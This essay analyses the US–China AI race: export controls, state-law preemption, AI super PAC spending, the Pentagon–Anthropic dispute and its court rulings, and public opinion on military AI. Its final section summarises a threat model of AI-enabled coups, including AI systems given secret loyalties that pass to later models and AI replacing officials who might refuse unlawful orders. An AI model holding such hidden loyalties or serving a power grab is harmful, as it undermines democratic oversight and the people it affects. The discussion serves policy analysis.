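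Ding quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who point out that the existing internet failed to liberate China, Russia or Iran. They see no better reason to think a Chinese-style internet would make other countries repressive. AI could influence people more than internet cables do, since a chatbot can refuse to discuss a massacre. But people who download a model can change it. The American company Perplexity, for example, offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 with further training to remove censorship.

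Amodei's coalition would be a better way to spread norms than exports alone, because membership would have conditions. Countries would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards similar to those he proposed for the United States. However, when he published the plan, the United States, which he expects to lead the coalition, did not yet meet those conditions because its agencies could still buy personal data in bulk for surveillance.

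### Who decides in the leading democracy?

An AI lab in a democracy is not itself run democratically. Its executives decide what to build and when, subject to their investors and any applicable laws. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone. Liu works for a competitor, but an American could share the concern, since nobody outside these companies can vote on what they do.

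The obvious reply is that Americans can elect a Congress that regulates the labs, while people in China have no such power. Amodei agrees that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI. He wants outside experts to test the most powerful models and the government to be able to block releases that pose unacceptable risks. He also cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Testing would do more for democratic control than the trust, whose members the public does not elect. But the United States still had no detailed safety standards for its models in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

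Most Americans would accept slower AI progress for the sake of safety, though polls do not settle whether they would let China pass the United States. Amodei calls public concern a sign that democratic accountability is working, and rejects the industry's idea that AI merely needs better marketing. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress. According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. If voters wanted to slow down more than that, their government would have to override them to protect democracy. Elected governments do sometimes override majorities on security, but they have to defend the decision at the next election.

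Citizens of allied countries cannot vote the American government out. In early June 2026, Anthropic widened access to its Mythos models to 150 organisations worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the order covered citizens of allied countries, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that the company disabled the models for everyone because it could not easily restrict access by nationality.

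The US government said that users could get around the models' safety rules, but Anthropic called the problem minor. DW reported that the "kill switch" stunned allies. The models stayed offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

A month earlier, Anthropic had urged Washington to lock other countries into "trusted American infrastructure". Amodei's coalition would leave each member in full control of its own affairs, but that would still let the United States issue orders like the one in June, which cut off every other country. This gives allies a reason to build their own AI, or to use open-weight models, which no foreign government can switch off remotely. It is not an argument for a Chinese lead, because allies would have no more say over Chinese decisions than over American ones.

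### What Anthropic stands to gain

Anthropic would profit from every policy it recommended in its May paper. Chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, and export promotion would bring it customers. MLex's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI startups of illicit distillation* reports that Anthropic itself complained that distillation could erode its competitive advantage as well as threaten national security. The May paper's timing also helped Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that the paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls.

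Chinese state media have emphasized these interests. An expert quoted in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) called Amodei's later warnings about China "hostile" and "groundless". Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticized the company for not calling for dialogue. These outlets aren't neutral either, because they speak for a government that wants the controls lifted.

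Anthropic also does business with the US government, whose power Amodei wants to limit. The Decoder reports that critics point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps US immigration authorities track migrants. But the company fell out with the Pentagon in February over the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Axios writes that no lab has pushed harder for regulation. These positions could cost Anthropic money, which makes its concern for democracy more believable.

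The May paper's recommendations, however, include none of those domestic limits. Amodei proposed his a month later, in a separate essay. A legislator who followed only the paper could widen the American lead without better protecting Americans from their own government.

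## Is winning meant to keep AI in private hands?

The Trump administration wants American companies to win the AI race with as little government interference as possible. Private enterprise may help the country win, because firms that compete for customers are supposed to move faster than a state programme. Preserving it may also be part of the reason for winning. Americans can mostly build and sell things without asking officials first, and a country that gave this up to beat China would have lost something it was trying to protect.

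The difference matters when speed and private control conflict. Someone who values private enterprise only as a way to win should abandon it if a government-run project would be faster, while someone who sees it as part of the purpose of winning would accept a slower pace to keep it. The administration mostly defends private enterprise as a way to win, so its case depends on evidence that private development is faster.

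### The plan for winning

The administration set out its approach in July 2025 in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), under the heading "Winning the Race". In the introduction, Trump's advisers Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio predict that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards for AI and gain broad economic and military benefits. They also write that America must win this race as it won the space race, which is an odd precedent for private enterprise because a government agency ran the Moon landings.

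In December President Trump added an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The table lists the main measures in the two documents.

| Measure | What the administration proposed | How it is meant to beat China |
|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | Repeal federal rules that hinder AI, and limit AI funding for states with burdensome rules | Companies invent and spread new AI faster |
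| Faster building | Exempt many data-centre projects from full environmental review, and open federal land to them and their power plants | The United States catches up with China's fast-growing electricity grid |
| Exports | Sell chips, models, software and standards together to any country that joins an American alliance | Allies do not come to depend on Chinese technology |
| One national standard | Sue states over their AI laws, withhold some federal money from them, and ask Congress to override them | Companies do not have to follow up to 50 sets of rules |

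The case for faster building has the clearest connection to China. Data centres need a lot of electricity, and the White House notes that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China's grid has grown quickly. But a government could approve power lines and data centres faster and still require safety tests for the models that run in those data centres.

The administration's plan also gives the state a larger role than its language about red tape suggests, and would not leave AI entirely to the market. The government would buy language models only from developers whose systems it considers free of "top-down ideological bias". It would also fund research into how AI systems work, which the plan calls "poorly understood", and test frontier models for risks to national security.

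### The case against state laws

In July the White House still wrote that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" on AI. By December Trump was less accommodating. "To win," he wrote in the order, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", and he made three complaints about the states:

- Fifty different sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups.
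- Some states make companies build ideological bias into their models. Trump's example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to give false results in order to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.
- Some state laws regulate business beyond the state's borders, which the Constitution may forbid.

Only the first complaint is about speed. The other two could be correct even if China had no AI industry, and a Chinese lead would not make them stronger.

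On 9 January 2026 the attorney general created a task force to sue states, in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026). In April the department joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had filed against the Colorado law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Despite the threats, states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported.

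Some of the resistance came from Republicans. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee defeated Ted Cruz's attempt to ban state AI laws for ten years. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed overriding the states, and the White House annoyed some of Trump's supporters by fighting a Republican AI safety bill in Utah.

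A single national standard would answer the complaint about 50 sets of rules, and it would not have to be weak. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill to override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stricter version. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that this version would override state laws but also impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The Senate draft should satisfy a company that objects only to inconsistent rules, so a company that still objects wants less regulation, whether state or federal.

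### Do safety rules slow companies down?

The argument for light regulation is that competition among firms speeds up progress, rules slow the firms down, and slower American firms lose to China. The first claim has good support, because OpenAI and Google have pushed each other ever since OpenAI overtook its larger rival, but the other two are weaker.

To comply with rules, companies need staff to test models, write reports and answer officials, and this burden is heaviest for small companies. A firm with $5 million in revenue may not survive compliance costs of $1 million a year, which a firm with $10 billion would barely notice. Vice-President JD Vance warned in a Paris speech, which the White House quotes in its plan, that onerous regulation would unfairly benefit established companies. But the American lead depends on a few very large developers, and lawmakers can exempt everyone else.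 California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on the largest developers, who must publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

What matters for the race is how much time the rules cost. In June 2026 Sacks, by then out of the White House, warned that overregulation could cost the United States its lead, which he put at six to nine months, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Suppose that rules slow American progress by a fraction r while China continues at its old pace. The lead then lasts for

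lead in months ÷ r.

If rules slow American progress by 5 percent, a six-month lead lasts ten years. Rules would have to slow progress by 25 percent to use up that lead in two years. Even a three-month lead, closer to the gap between released models in December, would last five years at 5 percent. These estimates assume steady progress. If AI soon does most AI research, a small delay now could grow into a larger one, and the lead would disappear sooner.

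Many safety rules would not slow progress in this way. A month of testing before every release shortens the lead in released models by one month in total, because the developer can work on the next model during the testing.

There is little direct evidence of how much rules burden AI developers, and Trump's order contains no estimate. In one case, in June 2026, the Commerce Department's order on foreign users led Anthropic to take two models offline for nearly three weeks. The company must have lost sales and staff time, yet by 3 December a later version of one of those models, Fable, was the best model available to the public. A short interruption at one company cannot show how much permanent rules would burden developers, but it suggests that a developer can lose a few weeks and stay ahead.

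Rules can also help a country win. In its plan, the White House calls slow adoption the main obstacle to getting AI's full benefit, and blames it partly on distrust and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. If a hospital won't use AI until someone certifies it as safe, a good safety standard speeds up adoption. If the race is mainly about economic use, this is a serious argument against treating all regulation as a handicap.

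### China has rules too

Chinese companies already carry regulatory burdens, although the third step assumes that they are free of the ones American companies would face. China regulated chatbots before the United States did. Since August 2023 it has required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to keep the output in line with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also do a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content.

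The Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot built R1 and the Kimi models under these rules. They also had fewer chips and less money than their American rivals, yet they came within a few months of the frontier. If moderate regulation were enough to lose a race, they should have fallen much further behind.

The comparison is limited because the Chinese rules of 2023 cover public services but not research or internal use, so they do little to restrain the training of more powerful models. They also deal largely with censorship. An American law that restricted training itself could burden developers more than anything China has imposed so far. Nobody knows how close Chinese labs would be to American ones without the rules.

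Still, the effect of safety rules on the race depends on how much they burden each country relative to the other. If China enforces the safety standards it promised in November 2026, similar American rules would reduce the United States' lead only a little. The worry that only America will restrain itself becomes much more reasonable if Chinese officials ignore their own standards whenever a rival pulls ahead.

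### A few executives or one agency

Under private control, a few executives make decisions that affect people who never chose to deal with their companies. A customer who dislikes a chatbot can switch to another, but someone whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model the attackers used.

Defenders of private control reply that several competing firms check one another better than one state agency would. Customers can leave a company whose model is biased, and its best researchers can join a rival if its managers are reckless. Competitors also have a strong incentive to find and publicise each other's faults. A state agency's mistakes affect the whole country, and a president can appoint people who use its powers against opponents.

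This reply is convincing about prices, bias and censorship, where customers can see what is wrong and go elsewhere, but much less so about catastrophic risk. A company that spends longer on safety bears the whole burden, while everyone benefits, including its competitors. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, more competitors usually meant a higher risk of disaster. Rivalry could also end if one company's AI became good enough to improve itself faster than anyone else's, leaving the other firms unable to act as a check on it.

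There are also options besides leaving AI to several firms or giving it to one agency. A government can test models without building or owning them, and courts and legislatures can restrain the testing agency. Anyone who thinks many imperfect checks are safer than one should also hesitate to stop 50 state legislatures from regulating AI. The administration's policy, which it justifies by the need for speed, would end much of the competition among lawmakers while preserving it among companies.

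### Who Americans want in charge

Voters are divided over who should oversee AI. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 28 percent wanted the technology industry to do it, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president, according to Balara. About one in ten thought nobody should regulate it. The industry came first only because support for government oversight, 61 percent in total, was split among three options.

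Voters who wanted companies to monitor their own AI products did not necessarily want AI developed quickly. Women and younger voters leaned towards company monitoring, but they were also more likely than men and older voters to want slow development. Some of them may have preferred companies because they doubt that politicians understand the technology.

Most of Trump's voters do not want a free market in AI either. In the Politico Poll of May 2026, only 13 percent of them said the federal government should stay out and let the market decide. About three-quarters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out in detail. Dean Ball, who led the drafting of the Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters generally do not accept that no regulation is best. He also thought Americans wanted something moderate and did not want to shut AI down.

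The poll's results on who should set the rules are more favorable to the administration. Among Trump's voters, 59 percent chose the federal government and 24 percent the states. Kamala Harris's voters also preferred federal rules, by 51 percent to 27. The poll therefore found support for a single national standard, but much less for a minimal one.

The argument for racing China has its greatest appeal among Trump's most committed supporters, but even among them it lacks majority support. Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement split evenly, with 42 percent for developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China and 42 percent for putting safe and well-regulated AI first, even if China then develops faster. Among his other voters, 54 percent put safety first.

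In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, while 24 percent had some or a lot. Consistent with this, 86 percent in the same poll would make companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The word "independent" may be important, because a company cannot meet such a standard by checking itself. This distrust is harder to reconcile with Fox's poll, in which 28 percent of voters would let the industry oversee itself. But Fox made voters pick one overseer, and a voter who distrusts AI executives could still trust Congress less.

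### AI money in the midterms

The companies took the dispute over regulation into the November 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs. These are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks dominated, each with one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes their aims and donors. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

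Both sides have interests to protect. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in start-ups, which suffer most from the cost of compliance. Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company, and strict rules might hurt it less than its rivals. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not be spent on elections. OpenAI's position is less consistent. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) points out that the company's top strategist described working state by state as "reverse federalism" while its president helped pay for the campaign to override the states.

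China featured most openly in the messages of Build American AI, a non-profit offshoot of Leading the Future. The group began campaigning for federal rather than state regulation in October 2025, and it does not have to name its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). It paid social media personalities to promote American AI. *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI*, a WIRED investigation, describes two phases. In the first, lifestyle influencers praised American innovation, and at least one labelled the post as an advertisement without disclosing who had paid for it. The second phase was about China, and IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports that the campaign encouraged influencers to discuss how Chinese progress could endanger American jobs, private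 data and national security.

By late August the group had about $50 million and was turning to a campaign for data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It argued that the United States should build what it needs to lead the world in AI while protecting families and communities, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The group was using the AI race as a reason for people to accept data centres near their homes.

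*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, most of it before November. The largest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. (Sledge's count of campaign filings gives a slightly lower combined total, $21.3 million.) Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get an opponent of regulation. By then, groups in favour of regulation had outspent their rivals nationally, nearly $28 million to $22 million (Fortune, 2026).

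After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested seats in the general election. In the biggest exception, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night.

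Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Its own candidate had lost the most expensive race, and most Republicans backed by either network also lost. Democrats did well across the country, so many of those Republicans would probably have lost whatever their views on AI. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by the two industries lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, but that count combines AI money with a lot of cryptocurrency money.

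The results are better evidence of the money's limits. Tens of millions of dollars spent on an appeal to American leadership did not make data centres popular, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress. Many Democrats had wanted to wait until then to legislate on AI, because they considered the proposed federal safeguards weaker than the state laws they would replace.

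## Is winning meant to give the state power over AI?

Some supporters of an American lead want it to strengthen the American state. They argue that if AI determines which country wins wars, the government must be able to use it without a company's permission. A lead held by private firms would then be incomplete, because a firm could refuse to sell to the armed forces or let a foreign spy copy its models.

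How much control this argument supports depends on how powerful AI becomes. In the United States, private companies build fighter jets, and the government decides which foreign countries may buy them. If AI brings an ordinary military advantage, the same arrangement should be enough. But few people would let a company own the only atomic bomb, so someone who expects AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage has more reason to want the government in charge.

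### From customer to owner

Proposals for state power over AI range from buying it to owning it.

| Role of the state | What the state gains | What companies keep | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Use of the AI that companies agree to sell | Ownership, and the right to refuse a contract | The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic |
| Regulator with access | Tests of new models, and perhaps the power to block them | Ownership and most business decisions | The Senate's September 2026 draft bill |
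| Partner | A say in what companies build, and first use of it | Part ownership, fees or profits | Leopold Aschenbrenner's government project |
| Owner | Control of the models, computers and staff | At most, work as contractors | The American monopoly on nuclear materials after 1946 |

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress would fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give orders for their supplies the highest priority rating, which puts them ahead of a supplier's other work. This is weaker than the state ownership that the name suggests. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who promoted the idea, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the military.

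*Situational Awareness*, by Aschenbrenner, went further and predicted that the government would start an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. He expected the leading labs and cloud companies to join in a formally voluntary venture that the national security agencies would in effect run. He argued that only the state could keep the work from Chinese spies, and that a military chain of command under elected leaders was safer than a chief executive with the same power.

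The closest thing so far to a state-led AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. It combines data and computers from the government's national laboratories with AI from private companies to speed up science, but it does not put the state in charge of frontier models.

A state project would not obviously bring more money. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of American output, which would be roughly $120 billion a year today. In 2025, private AI investment in the United States was more than twice that. The better arguments for a state project concern security and coordination. Merging the labs would end the race among American companies, and in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, fewer competitors usually means less danger. But a single national project might provoke a Chinese one.

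Full ownership has a precedent in the 1946 law that gave the state a monopoly on nuclear materials. Congress began to open the industry to private firms in 1954. People usually cite the Manhattan Project instead, but private contractors did much of its work, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran its plutonium plant. AI would be harder for the state to take over than nuclear materials were because millions of businesses already use it.

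### Karp and the duty to serve

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argues that technology companies should serve the state whether or not it owns them. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), written with his colleague Nicholas Zamiska, he says that Silicon Valley grew out of military research and government money during the Second World War and the Cold War. In his view, its engineers have prospered under the protection of a country they did little to defend, and have spent their talent on advertising and photo-sharing apps. He concludes that they have a duty to help defend the country, including by building AI weapons, which its adversaries will build in any case.

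Karp's main example of failure is Google. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company let the contract lapse. Karp thinks engineers who refuse such work put their own judgement above that of the elected government while still enjoying the security it provides.

Palantir later worked on Maven, so Karp is describing a duty that his company is paid to perform. His argument could still be right, but it proves less than he needs. Companies can also repay a debt to the public through taxes, and owing a debt to the country doesn't oblige them to do whatever its present government asks. The argument also doesn't settle whether a company that serves the military may set conditions.

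### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already supplying the military when it fell out with the Pentagon over how its AI could be used. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without human control.

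In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude for a new platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing laws did not address.

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.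 The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

Amodei refused. A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies were given six months to phase it out. Hegseth then barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. That would have covered a defence contractor that used Claude only to answer customers' questions. The government had never before applied the supply-chain label to an American company, according to the court opinion reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

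The Pentagon had a serious argument. The president and Congress answer to voters for how the country fights, while a software supplier does not. Commanders also could not rely on a weapon that might need a company's approval in the middle of a battle. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction.

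But this is an argument for buying from another supplier, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to make that easier. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, so the Pentagon could get AI without Anthropic. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater", though he was judging a competitor that had just taken his customer. The dispute was about whether the Pentagon could also punish a supplier for refusing its terms.

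The government did not consistently treat Anthropic as a threat either. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

The episode also shows that officials wanted more from the AI race than a lead over China. Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities", yet he was willing to lose it to keep control over how the military uses AI. The loss was smaller if rival models were nearly as good, but a government that cared only about staying ahead of China would have had little reason to stop defence contractors from using Claude in their civilian work.

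### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* covers the case in the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Early decision | 26 March: blocked the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
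| Main decision | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| View of the security risk | The government showed no real basis for fearing sabotage | The Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude might be unreliable |
| View of free speech | The government unlawfully punished criticism | The Pentagon did not violate Anthropic's rights |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found the government's case weak. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after the government had already taken two of the three measures Anthropic was challenging. He warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government then argued instead that it could not trust a company that criticised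 it in the press. Lin ruled that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic, though she also said the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

The Washington court gave the Pentagon more room to judge the risk. In April it had weighed the limited financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military gets vital technology during a war. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority in the September ruling thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law was meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

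The majority's worry about built-in restrictions has some basis. Training, unlike a contract, can stop a model from answering, and in 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, while the Pentagon had a version made for national security work. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it, and Michael did not explain in his memo why those tests would miss such a problem.

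Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The California decision remained in effect after the Washington one, so the government-wide ban was still blocked, but the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that American companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive branch.

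Anthropic is an interested party, but many of its supporters had no stake in its sales. Retired senior officers and former heads of the armed services filed a brief supporting it, as did civil liberties groups, employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google, and the industry lobby group TechNet. If the Pentagon wins, it will be able to pressure AI companies without owning them, since the threat of losing every defence contractor as a customer may make a company drop its conditions.

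### What people accept from military AI

The public's objections to military AI are closest to one of Anthropic's two limits. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, the political scientist Andreas Jungherr and two colleagues had the polling firm Ipsos survey 9,000 people in January 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. They preregistered the study by recording their predictions and methods before collecting the data, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as one they had expected.

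Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses differed in whether they involved killing and how much autonomy the AI had.

| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies information for decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for air strikes |
| Proposes actions to people | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack during combat |
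| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

In every country, people were more comfortable with the non-lethal uses than with the lethal ones, and least comfortable with the system that kills by itself. Still, that system's average score fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. The question described a defensive system, so an autonomous weapon for attack would probably have scored lower. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in support.

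The best predictor of support was a favourable view of AI in general. After adjusting for the other factors, people who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher rated the six military uses 0.45 points higher on average. The next best predictor was hawkishness, or willingness to use military force, at 0.17 points. A moral objection to machines that kill reduced support for the fully autonomous lethal system but made almost no difference to support for the six uses together. This suggests that people with that objection do not usually extend it to evacuation routes or satellite images.

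People who saw more risk in AI supported its military use slightly more, by 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk, although the researchers had predicted they would support it less. One explanation is that people who think AI is dangerous also think it is powerful, and don't want their own army to be without it when other armies have it. The same reasoning drives the AI race, and if this explanation is right, warnings about AI could increase support for military AI. Another explanation is that some people see AI as important, for good and ill, and rate both its benefits and its risks highly.

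People's tendency to agree with survey statements might also explain the result. Someone who gives high ratings to everything will seem both worried about AI and keen on its military use. This tendency would also help explain why confidence in international rules went with more support for military AI, when the researchers had predicted less. A one-time survey cannot separate these explanations.

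The results give some support to Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons, the use that makes people most uneasy. But they do not show that people want a company to set the limit. The survey had no questions about who should decide or about surveillance of a country's own citizens, and it took place before Hegseth's ultimatum. Americans could share Anthropic's worry and still want Congress or the Pentagon to deal with it, especially since about three-quarters of them have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies.

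### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a federal task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice-President JD Vance and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before the announcement, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

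Trump said the Super Intelligence Force would coordinate the government's work on AI so that the United States leads in it. It would also consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported that he had not said what powers it would have.

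By mid-October the force had a charter and a 120-day timetable ending in February 2027. It had also told AI labs to report incidents in which their systems behave in unintended ways. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

A president cannot give a task force new legal powers over private companies just by creating it, even though that demand makes this one look like a regulator. Such powers have to come from Congress or from laws that already empower the departments its members run. The force's influence may therefore be mostly informal. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, companies that sell to the government might comply with requests they could legally refuse.

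### Power won abroad and used at home

A state strong enough to win the AI race might also be too strong for its own citizens to control. The fullest version of this objection is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published in April 2025 for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy:

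- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one person rather than to the law.
- Someone who helps to build the AI could give it a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to later models that it helps to design.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or developing weapons.

The first danger is that AI could replace the officials whose refusal can make a coup fail. In a hypothetical plot that needs 20 officials, each with an independent 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If AI does the work of 15 of them, the chance that the remaining five all cooperate is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Real officials watch what their colleagues do, so refusals tend to cluster, but each replacement still removes someone who might have refused.

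A single national project would increase all three dangers, because one organisation would hold the best AI and one set of developers could corrupt it. The project would also combine the labs' technical knowledge with the state's control of the army and police. If the state instead buys from several companies, it has less control over each, and more people could block a leader's unlawful plans.

Supporters of state power reply that elected governments are more accountable than firms. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president but not Amodei or Altman, and courts can review what an agency does. In Anthropic's case, a judge blocked the president's order within a month. Davidson and his colleagues also consider company leaders a danger, so keeping AI in private hands does not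 remove the risk of a coup.

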